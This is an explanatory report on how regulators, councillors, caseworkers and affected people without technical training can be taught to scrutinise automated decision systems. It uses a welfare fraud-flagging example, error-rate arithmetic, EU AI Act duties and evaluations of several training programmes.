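# Training non-technical people to scrutinise AI systems: methods and evidence

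## What training people to scrutinise AI means

Training people to scrutinise AI means teaching people who have no technical background and did not build an automated system to find its faults and ask those responsible to justify it. Trainees include regulators, councillors, caseworkers and people subject to decisions these systems help to make. The training takes the form of plain-language courses, workshops where lay people help to shape a system, and audits they carry out themselves.

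A typical setting is a city committee with no data scientist. The welfare department asks it to approve a system that reads benefit applications and flags some for investigation. (Amsterdam's city government was in a similar situation with its own welfare algorithm.) The only figure in the supplier's summary is that the system is right about 94.6% of applications. Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications a year and 300 of them contain something wrong. The system flags 600 applications, but only 180 of those are among the 300. The other 420, or seven in ten, come from people whose applications were in order, and the system misses 120 applications that do contain something wrong. The supplier's figure is still true because the system correctly leaves 9,280 applications alone, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 97%.

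The members can see the problem here without knowing how to build a model. They need to know that one accuracy figure can hide two very different kinds of mistake, and that they should ask for a count of each. They should also ask which past cases the developers used to build the system, since investigators may have spent years looking mainly at certain neighbourhoods. It is also useful to ask whether the mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, what happens to a person after a flag, and who can overrule the flag. With the answers, the committee can refuse the system, approve only a trial, or approve it on condition that mistaken flags stay under a set limit and that the committee gets a report after six months.

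### The terms

*Oversight* is the power and practice of checking an AI system and having it corrected, restricted or stopped. The committee exercises oversight when it withholds approval until the department cuts the number of mistaken flags. *Scrutiny* is the part of oversight that consists of finding faults and asking for justification, with or without the power to act. A claimants' association scrutinises the system when it asks why so many single parents are flagged, even though it cannot switch the system off. *AI literacy* is the knowledge and skills a person needs to understand, question and judge an AI system. A councillor who hears "94.6%" and asks how many of the flagged applications were in order shows some AI literacy.

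An *affected person* is someone an AI system helps make decisions about, whether or not they use the system, such as an applicant who has never seen the software that flagged her. In *co-design*, affected people and others outside the technical team help decide what a system, or a tool for checking it, should do. For instance, former claimants might work with the developers to decide which facts about a household the system may use. In a *participatory audit*, people without AI expertise assess an existing or planned system against stated standards. For example, a panel of residents could check a sample of flagged files against the city's rules on fair treatment. Participants' influence can range from giving an opinion to sharing the decision.

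The remaining terms describe mistakes. A *wrongful flag* (statisticians call it a false positive) is a case that a system marks as suspect although nothing is wrong with it. The imaginary city has 420 of them. *Over-reliance* is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, for example when a caseworker opens an investigation because of a flag even though the file is in order. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the output when it is right, for example when a caseworker who no longer believes the system closes a flagged file that contains a false statement.

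It is easy to reduce one of these errors by increasing the other. Imagine a caseworker who accepts 90% of correct flags and 60% of wrongful ones. After a course on the dangers of AI she accepts 70% of the correct flags and 40% of the wrongful ones. Her over-reliance has dropped by 20 percentage points, which looks like a success, but her under-reliance has risen by the same amount. She has become more suspicious of every flag and no better at telling a good one from a bad one. What the course should have improved is her *discrimination between right and wrong outputs*: how much more often she accepts correct outputs than incorrect ones. That gap was 30 points before the course and is 30 points after it. (The phrase needs writing out in full, because "discrimination" in debates about AI usually means unfair treatment.)

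### Three groups with different views of the system

Officials who oversee a system from outside, such as members of the committee or a regulator, see documents and totals but rarely individual files. Their decisions cover the whole system: whether the city should buy it, on what terms, and when to stop using it.

Staff who check single outputs are in nearly the opposite position. A caseworker can see both the application and the system's flag on her screen, and she can set the flag aside. But if she handles ten flags a week, she will have trouble noticing that the system treats one district more harshly than another, and even if she notices, she usually has no authority to change the system.

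People affected by a decision know things that neither the committee nor the caseworker can look up. An applicant knows, for example, that the "undeclared income" in her file was a loan from her sister. She often doesn't know that software had any part in the decision, and she can challenge it through a complaint or an appeal.

A lesson that helps one audience can therefore be useless to another. Practice on individual files with known answers helps caseworkers but not a committee, which benefits from learning to read a table of error rates by group. Likewise, an experiment in which caseworkers caught more errors after training is weak evidence that the training would help committees ask better questions.

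### From learning to less harm

The case for training rests on a chain of five links. In the benefits example they look like this:

1. *Learning.* The committee members come to understand what a wrongful flag is and how an accuracy figure can conceal hundreds of them.
2. *Better scrutiny.* At the meeting they ask for the number of wrongful flags, and notice that the supplier's answer leaves out one group of applicants.
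3. *Uptake.* In response to their feedback, the department makes and documents a change to the system, or decides to stop it.
4. *Changed system.* The system in daily use actually behaves differently.
5. *Less harm.* Fewer people go through a needless investigation, lose money they were due, or give up on applying.

Each step can succeed while the next one fails. People can answer every question in a quiz on false positives correctly and still say nothing when a confident supplier presents a slide with a mistake in it. (Researchers can test for this by planting a mistake in the material, called a *seeded error*, and seeing whether anyone finds it.) A committee can ask the right question and receive a polite reply that changes nothing. It is less obvious that uptake can leave the system's behaviour largely unchanged. Suppose the developers agree to delete postcodes from the data and record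 that they did. If rent levels and school names remain, the model may infer the neighbourhood from those and flag much the same people as before. Even a system that produces half as many wrongful flags may do as much damage as before if investigators use the time saved to pursue each remaining person twice as hard.

If each of the four steps after the first succeeded half the time, given success at the step before, training that did teach people something would lead to less harm in one case out of sixteen. The one-half is invented, and the true rates surely differ from place to place, but the calculation is a reason to be wary of any programme that measures its results with a quiz and describes its benefits in terms of justice.

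A fall in wrongful flags doesn't prove that the training worked, either. The number may fall in the same year the committee takes a course because the department lost its budget for investigations, or because a newspaper embarrassed it. To credit the course, evaluators have to show the steps that led from it to the fall, or compare the city with similar ones whose committees had no training.

### What European law asks for

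The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a general duty on AI literacy and stricter rules on human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines AI literacy broadly, as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under their own authority for professional purposes. In the benefits example, the supplier is the provider and the city is the deployer.

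The definition thus gives affected people the same standing as companies and public bodies. *Recital 20*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, links literacy to "democratic control" and states that affected people should have the knowledge to understand how AI-assisted decisions will affect them. This aim is modest, because an applicant can understand that a flag will delay her rent money without knowing how to challenge the flag.

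The duty in Article 4 is narrower than the Act's definition of AI literacy. It requires providers and deployers to attend to the literacy of their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. Cabral (2025), in a legal analysis that predates the amendment described below, favoured reading Article 4 in the light of the definition. But the article mentions the people on whom a system is used only as a factor to consider when choosing the measures. The city must therefore think about benefit applicants when it plans a course for its caseworkers, but it need not train the applicants. Elected councillors who vote on the purchase are a doubtful case, since they neither operate nor use the system.

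The EU's legislators softened this duty in July 2026. The original *Article 4*, as published by the European Commission, applied from 2 February 2025 and required providers and deployers to act "to their best extent" to secure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, instead requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and states that they do not have to guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. The legislators' stated reasons were that a strict obligation did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller businesses in particular. The Commission and the member states must now support providers' and deployers' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

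The old text named a result, a sufficient level of AI literacy, which an inspector could at least have tried to check, although the words "to their best extent" meant it was hardly strict. What remains is a duty to make an effort at the first link of the chain. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), the policy institute Interface points out that a record of completed courses can show that training took place, but finding out whether anyone understands more than before requires some kind of assessment. Good assessments are scarce. A 2024 review that Interface cites found that the validated tests of AI literacy were made for students and the general population, and that researchers had not tested any of them across cultures. Interface therefore advises against certificates in AI literacy until a validated measure exists, because they could turn into box-ticking.

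The Act requires more of high-risk systems, so it matters whether the benefits system is one. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes systems that authorities use to determine whether people are legitimately entitled to a benefit. It excludes systems that only indicate which office or official should assess an application, without evaluating it. A supplier might describe a fraud flag as this kind of routing. That argument would be weak if the flag rests on a judgement that the claim looks suspect, but the committee should still ask for the supplier's classification in writing.

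If the system is high-risk, its provider has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the people with that task must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
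- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Under *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, the city, as deployer, must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. If it has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and alert the supplier and the supervising authority. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to the system, but this notice falls well short of training. *Recital 91* adds that the necessary competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy". Article 4 no longer refers to a level, so the idea remains only in this recital, for people who oversee high-risk systems. A recital guides how the law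 is read but creates no duty by itself.

Legal scholars doubt that these rules will do enough about over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's emphasis on providers does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the problem. A caseworker with four minutes per file will probably rely on the system's flag however well she understands the risk. Compliance is also hard to prove. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers a checklist that an auditor would use to confirm that the overseer has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to over-trust AI, and has a stop button. Such a list is simple to apply, but it may miss the Act's purpose of reducing risk. For example, an office could meet every item on the list even if nobody there had ever overruled the system.

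None of the Act's rules on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. For systems in service before the new date, public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. A committee that approves a benefits system in early 2027 may therefore be approving more than three years of use without the Act's oversight requirements. During that time, the caseworkers' training and their authority to overrule a flag will depend mostly on the conditions the committee attaches and on other applicable law, such as data protection.

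## Choosing whom to train and for which decisions

Planning a course backwards from the decision the trainee will have to make is safer than teaching AI in general. The planner looks for a fault in the system that would make that decision wrong, then for a question that would expose the fault. The course should teach the skill a person needs to ask that question and judge the answer. For example, a committee that sets its own conditions for a benefits system has to know which conditions are worth setting. A general course could cover neural networks, chatbots and the future of work and still leave the members with nothing to ask when they vote.

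The table applies the method to four invented cases.

| Who | Decision | Fault that would make it wrong | Question that would expose it | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to let a company go on selling software that ranks job applicants | The software wrongly rejects older applicants far more often, and the overall average hides this | "How many suitable applicants did it reject in each age group, out of how many?" | Reading error rates by group, and noticing a group that is missing or too small to judge |
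| Legislator | Whether to vote for a bill that lets the tax office pick people for audits with AI, provided an official reviews each case | The official has no time for a real review and approves nearly everything | "How long does a review take, and how often does the reviewer disagree with the system?" | Telling a safeguard on paper from one that changes outcomes |
| Ethics committee member | Whether to approve a hospital trial of software that picks patients for extra care | The software predicts the cost of care, so ill people who rarely see a doctor look healthy | "What exactly does it predict?" | Spotting when developers have measured one thing as a stand-in for another |
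| Benefit claimant | Whether to appeal when her payments stop | The system counted a loan from her sister as income | "Which facts about me did you use, and where did you get them?" | Comparing the record with her own papers and naming the mistake in an appeal |

The hospital case shows why it helps to look for the fault before writing the question. A committee member with some general knowledge of AI will probably ask how accurate the software is. The developers can truthfully say it is very accurate, because it may predict costs very well. The better question is shorter and needs less technical knowledge, but few people would think of it unless they had already seen a system fail this way.

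None of the four skills involves programming. The third column also supplies seeded errors for testing each course.

Sometimes the exercise shows that training is the wrong remedy. The claimant cannot ask about a flag she has never heard of, and a letter listing the facts behind the decision would help her more than a workshop. A course may do more good for welfare advisers, who see hundreds of files, than for claimants, who each see one. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, also point out that challenges to individual decisions are a valuable way to discover systemic errors. If forty claimants report that the system counted a family loan as income, the regulator learns of an error that no accuracy figure would have revealed.

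The method prepares people only for faults that somebody has thought of, so a committee that has practised on stand-in measures may miss a fault of a different kind. Letting people affected by a system's decisions help fill in the third column of the table would partly address this. For example, a claimant would probably think of the sister's loan sooner than a data scientist would.

### A workshop for lawmakers

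There is little published research on teaching lawmakers about AI. Hopsø and Svanæs, in *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians*, found no earlier literature on the subject when they designed a three-hour workshop in Norway. They began by interviewing five AI experts and five people aged 18 to 27 who had no education in computing.

All five young people knew that developers train AI models, but only one could give any detail of how. Most of them believed that an AI that drives cars would also be good with language. They talked about ChatGPT as if it were a person (one called it "very kind") without recognising that its designers had made it seem so, and many feared that AI would take over jobs or the world. (General-purpose models have since taken on many more kinds of task, so a teacher would have to put the point about cars more carefully today. A model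 that scores benefit applications still does nothing else.)

From the interviews Hopsø and Svanæs drew 22 learning outcomes, such as seeing how data affects accuracy and fairness, understanding why a neural network's output is hard to explain, and being able to identify ethical concerns. Five exercises, with some theory between them, were meant to achieve these outcomes:

- Participants sort twelve cards with tasks such as playing chess or understanding emotions by how hard each task is for people and for AI.
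- They stretch a piece of twine across a board of pushpins that stand for past house sales, so that it fits the pins as well as possible, and read off a price for a house of 150 square metres. The pins are the data and the twine is the model.
- They train an image classifier, Google's Teachable Machine, to tell squares, circles and triangles apart, and see how the quality of the examples affects the result.
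- They rate job applicants using data on a company's current employees, including gender and ethnicity, and discuss the bias that results.
- They play different parties who get hold of leaked health records and work out how each could misuse them with AI.

Three young politicians, all male and aged 15 to 17, tried the workshop in a university laboratory. In interviews afterwards, all three called it useful. One had never trained a model before and was struck that he could do it himself. Another said that people on his side of politics often dismiss bias as not real, and he thought it important that participants had learned how it arises.

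Hopsø and Svanæs conclude that the participants achieved the intended outcomes, but they base this on discussions during the session and interviews after it. They report no test of knowledge before or after the session. Covering 22 outcomes in three hours also leaves only about eight minutes for each. The teenagers' satisfaction is weak evidence that similar training would lead members of parliament to question a bill more sharply, and Hopsø and Svanæs themselves present the session as a pilot for a later workshop in parliament.

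The exercises are still worth borrowing, especially the one on hiring, which is closest to something a legislator may have to vote on. But the outcomes were based on what experts thought people should know about AI, not on a particular vote. To plan backwards from a vote, a trainer could follow the hiring exercise with a draft clause that permits hiring software and ask participants what they would amend.

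### Large courses for public servants

InnovateUS, an American non-profit initiative, has trained more than 250,000 public servants in AI, human-centred design and data analysis, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, by Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu. InnovateUS says its generative AI course takes about two hours, in seven short sections. The course covers what the technology can do, how to use it for daily tasks, and risks such as bias and invented facts.

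That is mostly training in using AI. It prepares an official to decide whether to rely on a chatbot's summary, a decision that can go badly wrong. Rainie and Porumbescu describe a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help draft a court report. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and did not notice that the text played down signs of danger. We can't tell from one case whether a two-hour course would have prevented this, though it seems reasonable to hope so. But learning to check a draft against case notes does not teach a caseworker to ask why a fraud system flags so many single parents.

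*51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) is based on 106,300 survey responses from before a course and 67,002 from after one, collected between June 2024 and May 2026. Of the respondents, 51% had never used generative AI, and another 14% had tried it privately but never at work. Among those who did not use it, 28% thought it did not apply to their job, 23% did not know how to use it, and 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to. Those who were unsure whether they were allowed to use it need a clear policy from their employer more than they need a course.

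After the training, participants, especially beginners, reported more confidence that they could think of practical uses. Blake notes that the surveys covered reported confidence and intended use, and that respondents were volunteers who do not represent the whole government workforce. The second survey also had only 63% as many responses as the first. Unless the analysts followed the same people throughout, average confidence could have risen because the least confident participants were more likely to skip the second survey, even if no individual became more confident.

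Confidence is also an awkward measure of training in scrutiny. An official who has learned how AI systems fail might reasonably leave a course less confident in them, and perhaps in herself. Evaluators who treat rising confidence as success would count her as a failure.

Rainie and Porumbescu write that training alone does not show whether learning turns into judgement, and they leave open whether it changes how a caseworker does her job or improves results for residents. According to The Living Library, when InnovateUS set up the research group that produced the report, its founders called the link between training and better public services their "core hypothesis". The link is still a hypothesis, and the evidence so far from 250,000 trainees is that they feel confident, which is not quite evidence that they have learned, let alone that harm has been reduced.

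Other large programmes publish even less about their effects. Rwanda made an online AI course compulsory for its whole public service, and nearly 200,000 people have completed it, according to Apolitical (2026), a learning platform for officials. Microsoft's *Skilling at Scale* reports about 100,000 participants at a civil servants' academy in Greece. These figures record only attendance and don't measure whether participants remembered what they were taught.

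### Training for ethics committees

Research ethics committees are a natural audience for this training because they often include lay members, already meet regularly to read proposals, and decide whether studies on human beings may go ahead. The EU-funded project irecs developed training for them on new technologies. The Embassy of Good Science's *IRECS trainer guide* covers modules on AI in health, biobanks, virtual reality and gene editing.

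The planners of irecs worked at least partly backwards from what learners should be able to do. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, they wrote a competence profile for each group of learners and learning objectives for each module. They used a model by the educationalist John Biggs, in which both teaching and assessment follow from such objectives. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* reports that, from late 2022, the team prepared the AI material by consulting experts, many of whom sat on ethics committees, about what committee members needed to learn and where existing reviews fell short. The team then developed a one-hour lecture to raise awareness and a three-hour module.

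The online version offers little evidence of learning. The Embassy of Good Science's *AI in Healthcare* ends with a private quiz, and the site collects none of the answers. Learners can then give their opinions of the module in a five-to-ten-minute questionnaire, which the project uses partly to evaluate its outcomes. CORDIS lists a final evaluation report among the project's results, but that evaluation cannot draw on quiz scores from this module. Privacy is reasonable, because a senior physician may not want colleagues to know that she failed a quiz on algorithms. Anonymous totals would have protected her just as well and shown which questions most people got wrong.

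Committee members' knowledge can be tested. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge* describes a study in Nepal, run from December 2022 to September 2023, in which researchers gave members of 11 health research committees a two-day course with about 12 hours of teaching and tested their knowledge. The members included laypersons as well as medical and nursing faculty. The same facilitators taught every workshop, and everyone who agreed to take part filled in a questionnaire immediately beforehand. The course covered research ethics in general, so the study is useful here as a model of evaluation rather than as evidence about AI. It is an imperfect model because all the committees had asked for the training, which suggests unusual motivation, and all of them received it, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

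The best-documented case of a committee at work is in policing. Since 2019 a volunteer ethics committee has advised the police in the West Midlands, the English region around Birmingham, on projects from the force's own data laboratory. It advises on scientific validity, the impact on individuals, proportionality, and likely benefits and risks, from the first proposal to possible use in operations (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2023). A committee that sees a project this early can ask for changes before the force depends on it.

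The committee is lay only in a limited sense. Its members' expertise covers data science, law, human rights, policing, ethics and the interests of victims and vulnerable groups. A member who represents victims of crime can consult a data scientist on the committee, which members of a typical council committee could not do.

Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the committee in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*. They interviewed members, police officers, data scientists and community representatives, and reviewed committee documents. Their main finding, according to the University of Northampton's *Northampton researchers help set the course for ethical use of artificial intelligence*, was that the committee led to more responsible use of AI and did not impede police work. As summarised in Northumbria University's *Police use of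 AI more responsible*, they call for enough time in meetings to understand technical details and how officers will use a system's output, and for attention to a wider range of human rights. They also warn that the public will trust these tools only if community representatives are "respected and visibly influential".

If a committee that includes data scientists needs more time for technical details, a council committee that has taken a short course will need it too. The police can save some of that time by preparing. A later presentation of the study, the University of Northampton's *BRAID webinar* (2025), stresses that the force must explain clearly how it will use a system, so that members can discuss benefits, harms and proportionality together.

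The favourable verdict needs some caution, partly because Marion Oswald, who led the research, also chairs the committee. Other members of the team carried out the interviews and analysis, which helps, but the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner has also listed the second author, Claire Paterson-Young, as a committee member. Interviews and documents can show what advice the committee gave and what people thought of it, but not how many faults it missed. Someone could test that by giving the committee a proposal with a deliberate error, or by comparing its advice with what happened once the proposed systems were in use.

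### Seats for affected people

West Midlands recruited its members partly through national advertisements and universities, which are good for finding specialists but poor for finding people the police's software has singled out. In *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, Lenhart (2026) proposes recruiting, training and paying affected people, and giving them a place in government decisions about AI. Her model is the Patient Representative Program of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States.

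That programme grew out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients demanded a say in the design of drug trials. The FDA began to involve patients formally in 1988, and the first patient representative sat on an advisory committee in 1993. There are now more than 200 representatives. They become temporary government employees, learn how the regulator works, and can prepare for meetings with its staff. The FDA pays their travel costs and replaces lost salary. They advise on matters such as which outcomes a trial should measure and how much risk symptom relief is worth. FDA employees told researchers that representatives have "a street sense" and ask questions that nobody else would.

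Lenhart matches these tasks with comparable ones in AI. Just as patients advise on tolerable side effects, people affected by an AI system could advise on acceptable error rates. They could also help define what counts as an AI incident, choose the measures for testing a system, and say what its makers should disclose. She recommends two pilots, one at the agency that does much of the federal government's buying and one at the institute that drafts technical standards, and suggests wording that Congress could put into future laws. For hiring software, the agencies could look for representatives through job centres and public libraries.

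Her proposed training covers the agency's procedures, why affected people's views matter, and ways to avoid feeling intimidated by academics and industry experts. The last item is sensible, since knowledge is of little use to someone who is afraid to speak. But the tasks in the table require more than this. A representative who advises on acceptable error rates must be able to tell a wrongful flag from a missed case and understand how reducing one kind of error affects the other.

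The analogy with medicines is weakest at recruitment. Patients usually know they are taking a drug, and many belong to organisations for people with the same illness. But as Lenhart acknowledges, an automated decision can affect people without their knowledge. Those who volunteer will tend to be those who found out, and they may differ from the rest in education or persistence.

An AI programme would probably also inherit some of the FDA's problems. Patients have complained that they don't know what effect they have on decisions, and because each of them advises on particular drugs, they find it hard to raise issues common to many drugs. They may also lack independence. RAPS's *Study*, a news item from a society for regulatory professionals, reports that at some FDA advisory meetings more than half of the patient and consumer representatives had connections to groups with active industry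 ties. Lenhart's draft law would seek people with little or no financial interest in AI suppliers. That might not exclude someone who owns no shares but volunteers for an advocacy group that a supplier funds, so an agency would have to ask about the group's funding too.

Lenhart has proposed a pilot, but there are no results yet. She wants any pilot to be evaluated on the representatives' experience and on their impact on final decisions. Impact matters more, because representatives can enjoy a programme that has no effect on decisions.

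### Lay members or experts

Hiring people who already understand AI, instead of training others, is difficult partly because of the cost. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel explains that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. He recommends that governments compare their salaries with the private sector's and raise them for specialised technical posts. Few cities could follow that advice for a committee that meets once a month.

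Borrowing experts from industry is cheaper, but it carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. Von Knebel explains that this can happen without bribery, because companies may share only selected evidence, and officials who cannot check it come to depend on the firms they oversee. The research he cites on staff who move between regulators and companies is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward independence. But commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office.

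A panel of experts can be unbalanced too. Von Knebel gives the example of the EU's expert group on AI guidelines, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group's guidelines were praised around the world, but the proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens were dropped.

The backward plan helps a public body decide which people it needs if the planner also asks who could tell whether each answer is true. When the ethics committee member asks what the hospital software predicts and hears "the cost of care", she can see the problem herself. The regulator who asks for rejections by age group receives a table drawn up by the company, which may have left out inconvenient data or counted "suitable" applicants in a flattering way. Practice in reading tables won't reveal that, so somebody has to rerun the test. Public money for experts should go first to this kind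 of checking, and a small authority that can't afford a permanent specialist could pay for an independent assessment of its riskiest systems.

An engineer can calculate how many needless investigations a system causes for each false claim it catches. Experts have no special authority to decide whether that ratio is acceptable, because this is a judgement about how to treat people. Elected members and claimants have more right to make it, so the case for training them doesn't depend on training being cheap. They need enough understanding to notice when a technical choice involves such a judgement.

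Training can recreate the dependence on industry it was meant to reduce. In Greece, Microsoft supplies the curriculum for the civil servants' academy, while a government centre leads the training. InnovateUS's *2024 Review* mentions a certificate programme for more than 300 public servants in partnership with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Neither arrangement proves that the teaching is slanted, and companies know their products well, but a supplier's course could be entirely accurate and still omit that a public body may refuse to buy.

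A public body can guard against this by writing the list of decisions, faults and questions itself before inviting anyone to teach. It should also write and mark the final exercise, and include at least one system that trainees should reject.

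## Explaining an AI system in plain language

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let the audience decide what an explanation of an AI system covered, a choice developers usually make. They gave people with little or no experience of AI a short description of a system, answered any questions they had, and then had them vote on whether to introduce the system.

Twelve of the 24 participants, mostly personnel counsellors and job-seekers, considered an algorithm built for Austria's public employment service to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality. Counsellors would have used the scores to choose support measures, but the service put the project on hold in 2021 after objections about privacy and never used the algorithm. The other twelve participants, mostly retired people, considered a wristband that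 raises an alarm when an elderly wearer falls and also tracks sleep, movement and eating.

Each participant had 30 minutes to ask questions. In the last 15 minutes, they could also use a list of sample questions, shortened from a question bank in *Questioning the AI* (2020). The question bank came from AI developers and designers.

The participants asked 388 questions. Nearly half (187) were about how the system worked technically, 89 about its use in practice, 69 about the background to its introduction and 43 about data. Many of the technical questions, and most of those about data, came up only after participants had read the list, which inflated the technical figures. Before reading it, they tended to ask what the system was for and how people would use it.

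Participants also asked different questions about the two systems. Of the 31 questions about which personal facts a system uses, 28 concerned the employment algorithm. Of the 31 questions about everyday use, such as charging the device or wearing it in the shower, 30 concerned the wristband. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know why the institution was introducing the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. One job-seeker asked about a right of appeal, and a retired participant asked who guarantees that the wristband "is not forced on you".

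A single plain answer could change someone's opinion. One counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the algorithm and learned that it also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor called that "quite discriminatory" and voted no. The employment algorithm received five votes for, six against and one abstention, while the wristband received eleven for and one against.

Nine participants became more confident in their decision, but only four said they understood the system better than at the start, and six said they understood it less well. A drop in self-reported understanding can be a sign of learning. One job-seeker said the conversation had made them realise how little they understood.

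### What a briefing should contain

With 24 people and one person answering, the study cannot show how common each question is among the public. It is more useful as a source of topics. Some important topics hardly came up: only two of the 388 questions were about misuse and four about who was responsible. Several participants also felt that they were missing something but could not say what. A briefing that only answers the audience's questions will have the same gaps, so its writer has to add some answers that nobody asked for. For the benefits system, a briefing should answer these questions:

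- Why does the department want the system, what does it do at present, and what will the change cost?
- What exactly does the system predict, from which facts about a person, and could any of those facts stand in for something else, such as a neighbourhood?
- Where did the past cases come from, and who is missing from them?
- Who sees the flag, how long do they have to check it, and who can overrule it?
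- How many mistakes of each kind does the system make, and in which groups?
- What happens to an applicant after a flag, how does she find out, and how can she correct an error or appeal?
- Who answers for the system, and who else could use it or its data?
- What happens if the committee says no?

Public registers of government AI will not provide many of these answers. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that the registers rarely collect information about appeals, risks, legal basis or external evaluation. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in Canada's federal register, which lists 409 systems but leaves out the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that they need. It concludes that the register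 presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than "contestable decision-making". A committee can use a register to learn that a system exists, but will have to ask the department for most other details.

The answers also have to be short enough to read. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed an assessment of an AI system into a card listing its purpose, data, benefits, risks and safeguards, and ways to report a problem. They tested it on 235 people in the United States: 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. The test used two supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Each participant read a card about one system and a full report about the other, and after each wrote an email arguing for or against that system.

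Raters scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used. Members of the public averaged 1.91 with the report and 2.92 with the card, and finished about a minute sooner with the card. The experts improved even more with the card, so brevity helps them too.

Emails scored higher if they were specific, reached a clear recommendation and covered risks and safeguards. Those are headings on the card, which may have made it easier to score well. The raters did not test whether readers would notice a mistake in the card, and an email can be persuasive even if it relies on a false figure. The card also gives few figures on performance, mainly accuracy, although Bogucka and colleagues note that designers could add error rates.

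### What "90% accurate" hides

Suppose a supplier tells the committee that its system is about 90% accurate, catches two-thirds of faulty applications and wrongly flags only 10% of sound ones. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Someone who has just heard "90%" may well guess that a flagged application has a 90% chance of being faulty.

The answer depends on how many applications are faulty, which the supplier has not mentioned. If 30 in every 1,000 are faulty, the system flags 20 of these and misses 10. It also flags 97 of the 970 sound applications. Only 20 of the 117 flags, or 17%, are therefore correct, and roughly five out of six flagged applications are sound.

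The same calculation in percentages uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how likely something is in the light of new evidence. The share of applications that are both faulty and flagged is divided by the share that are flagged at all:

(0.03 × 0.667) ÷ (0.03 × 0.667 + 0.97 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17

The supplier's 90% figure is accurate, if slightly rounded up, since the system is right about 893 applications. Nearly all of these (873) are sound applications that it leaves alone, as with the 94.6% in the earlier benefits example.

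Now split the sound applications into two groups, for instance applicants born in the country and applicants born abroad:

| Applications | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| Sound, first group | 56 | 644 | 700 | 8% |
| Sound, second group | 41 | 229 | 270 | 15% |
| All | 117 | 883 | 1,000 | 12% |

The supplier's 10% was an average that matches neither group's rate. An honest applicant in the second group is almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the first. At the first group's rate, the system would wrongly flag about 22 people in the second group instead of 41.

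Counts can also mislead without totals. A department could truthfully say that most wrongful flags, 56 out of 97, are in the first group, and the committee might conclude that the second group has no cause for complaint. Group size also affects how likely a gap is to arise by chance. With 700 and 270 people, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. If the second group had only 27 people, four wrongful flags would also come to 15%, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

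The table does not divide the 30 faulty applications by group, so nobody can tell from it whether the system misses more of them in one group than in the other. The committee should ask for that breakdown too.

### Why counts help, and when they are not enough

There is good evidence that people reason better from counts than from percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which 48 experienced physicians estimated how likely a patient with a positive screening test for bowel cancer was to have the disease. The 24 who received the relevant information as percentages gave answers ranging from 1% to 99%, when the right answer was about 5%. Of the 24 who received the same information as counts, 16 got it right.

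Most people do worse than those physicians. According to a review by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, about 4% of participants solve such problems when given percentages, and about 24% when given counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people given counts turn them back into probabilities and then get confused. Even those who keep the counts still have to do some arithmetic, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

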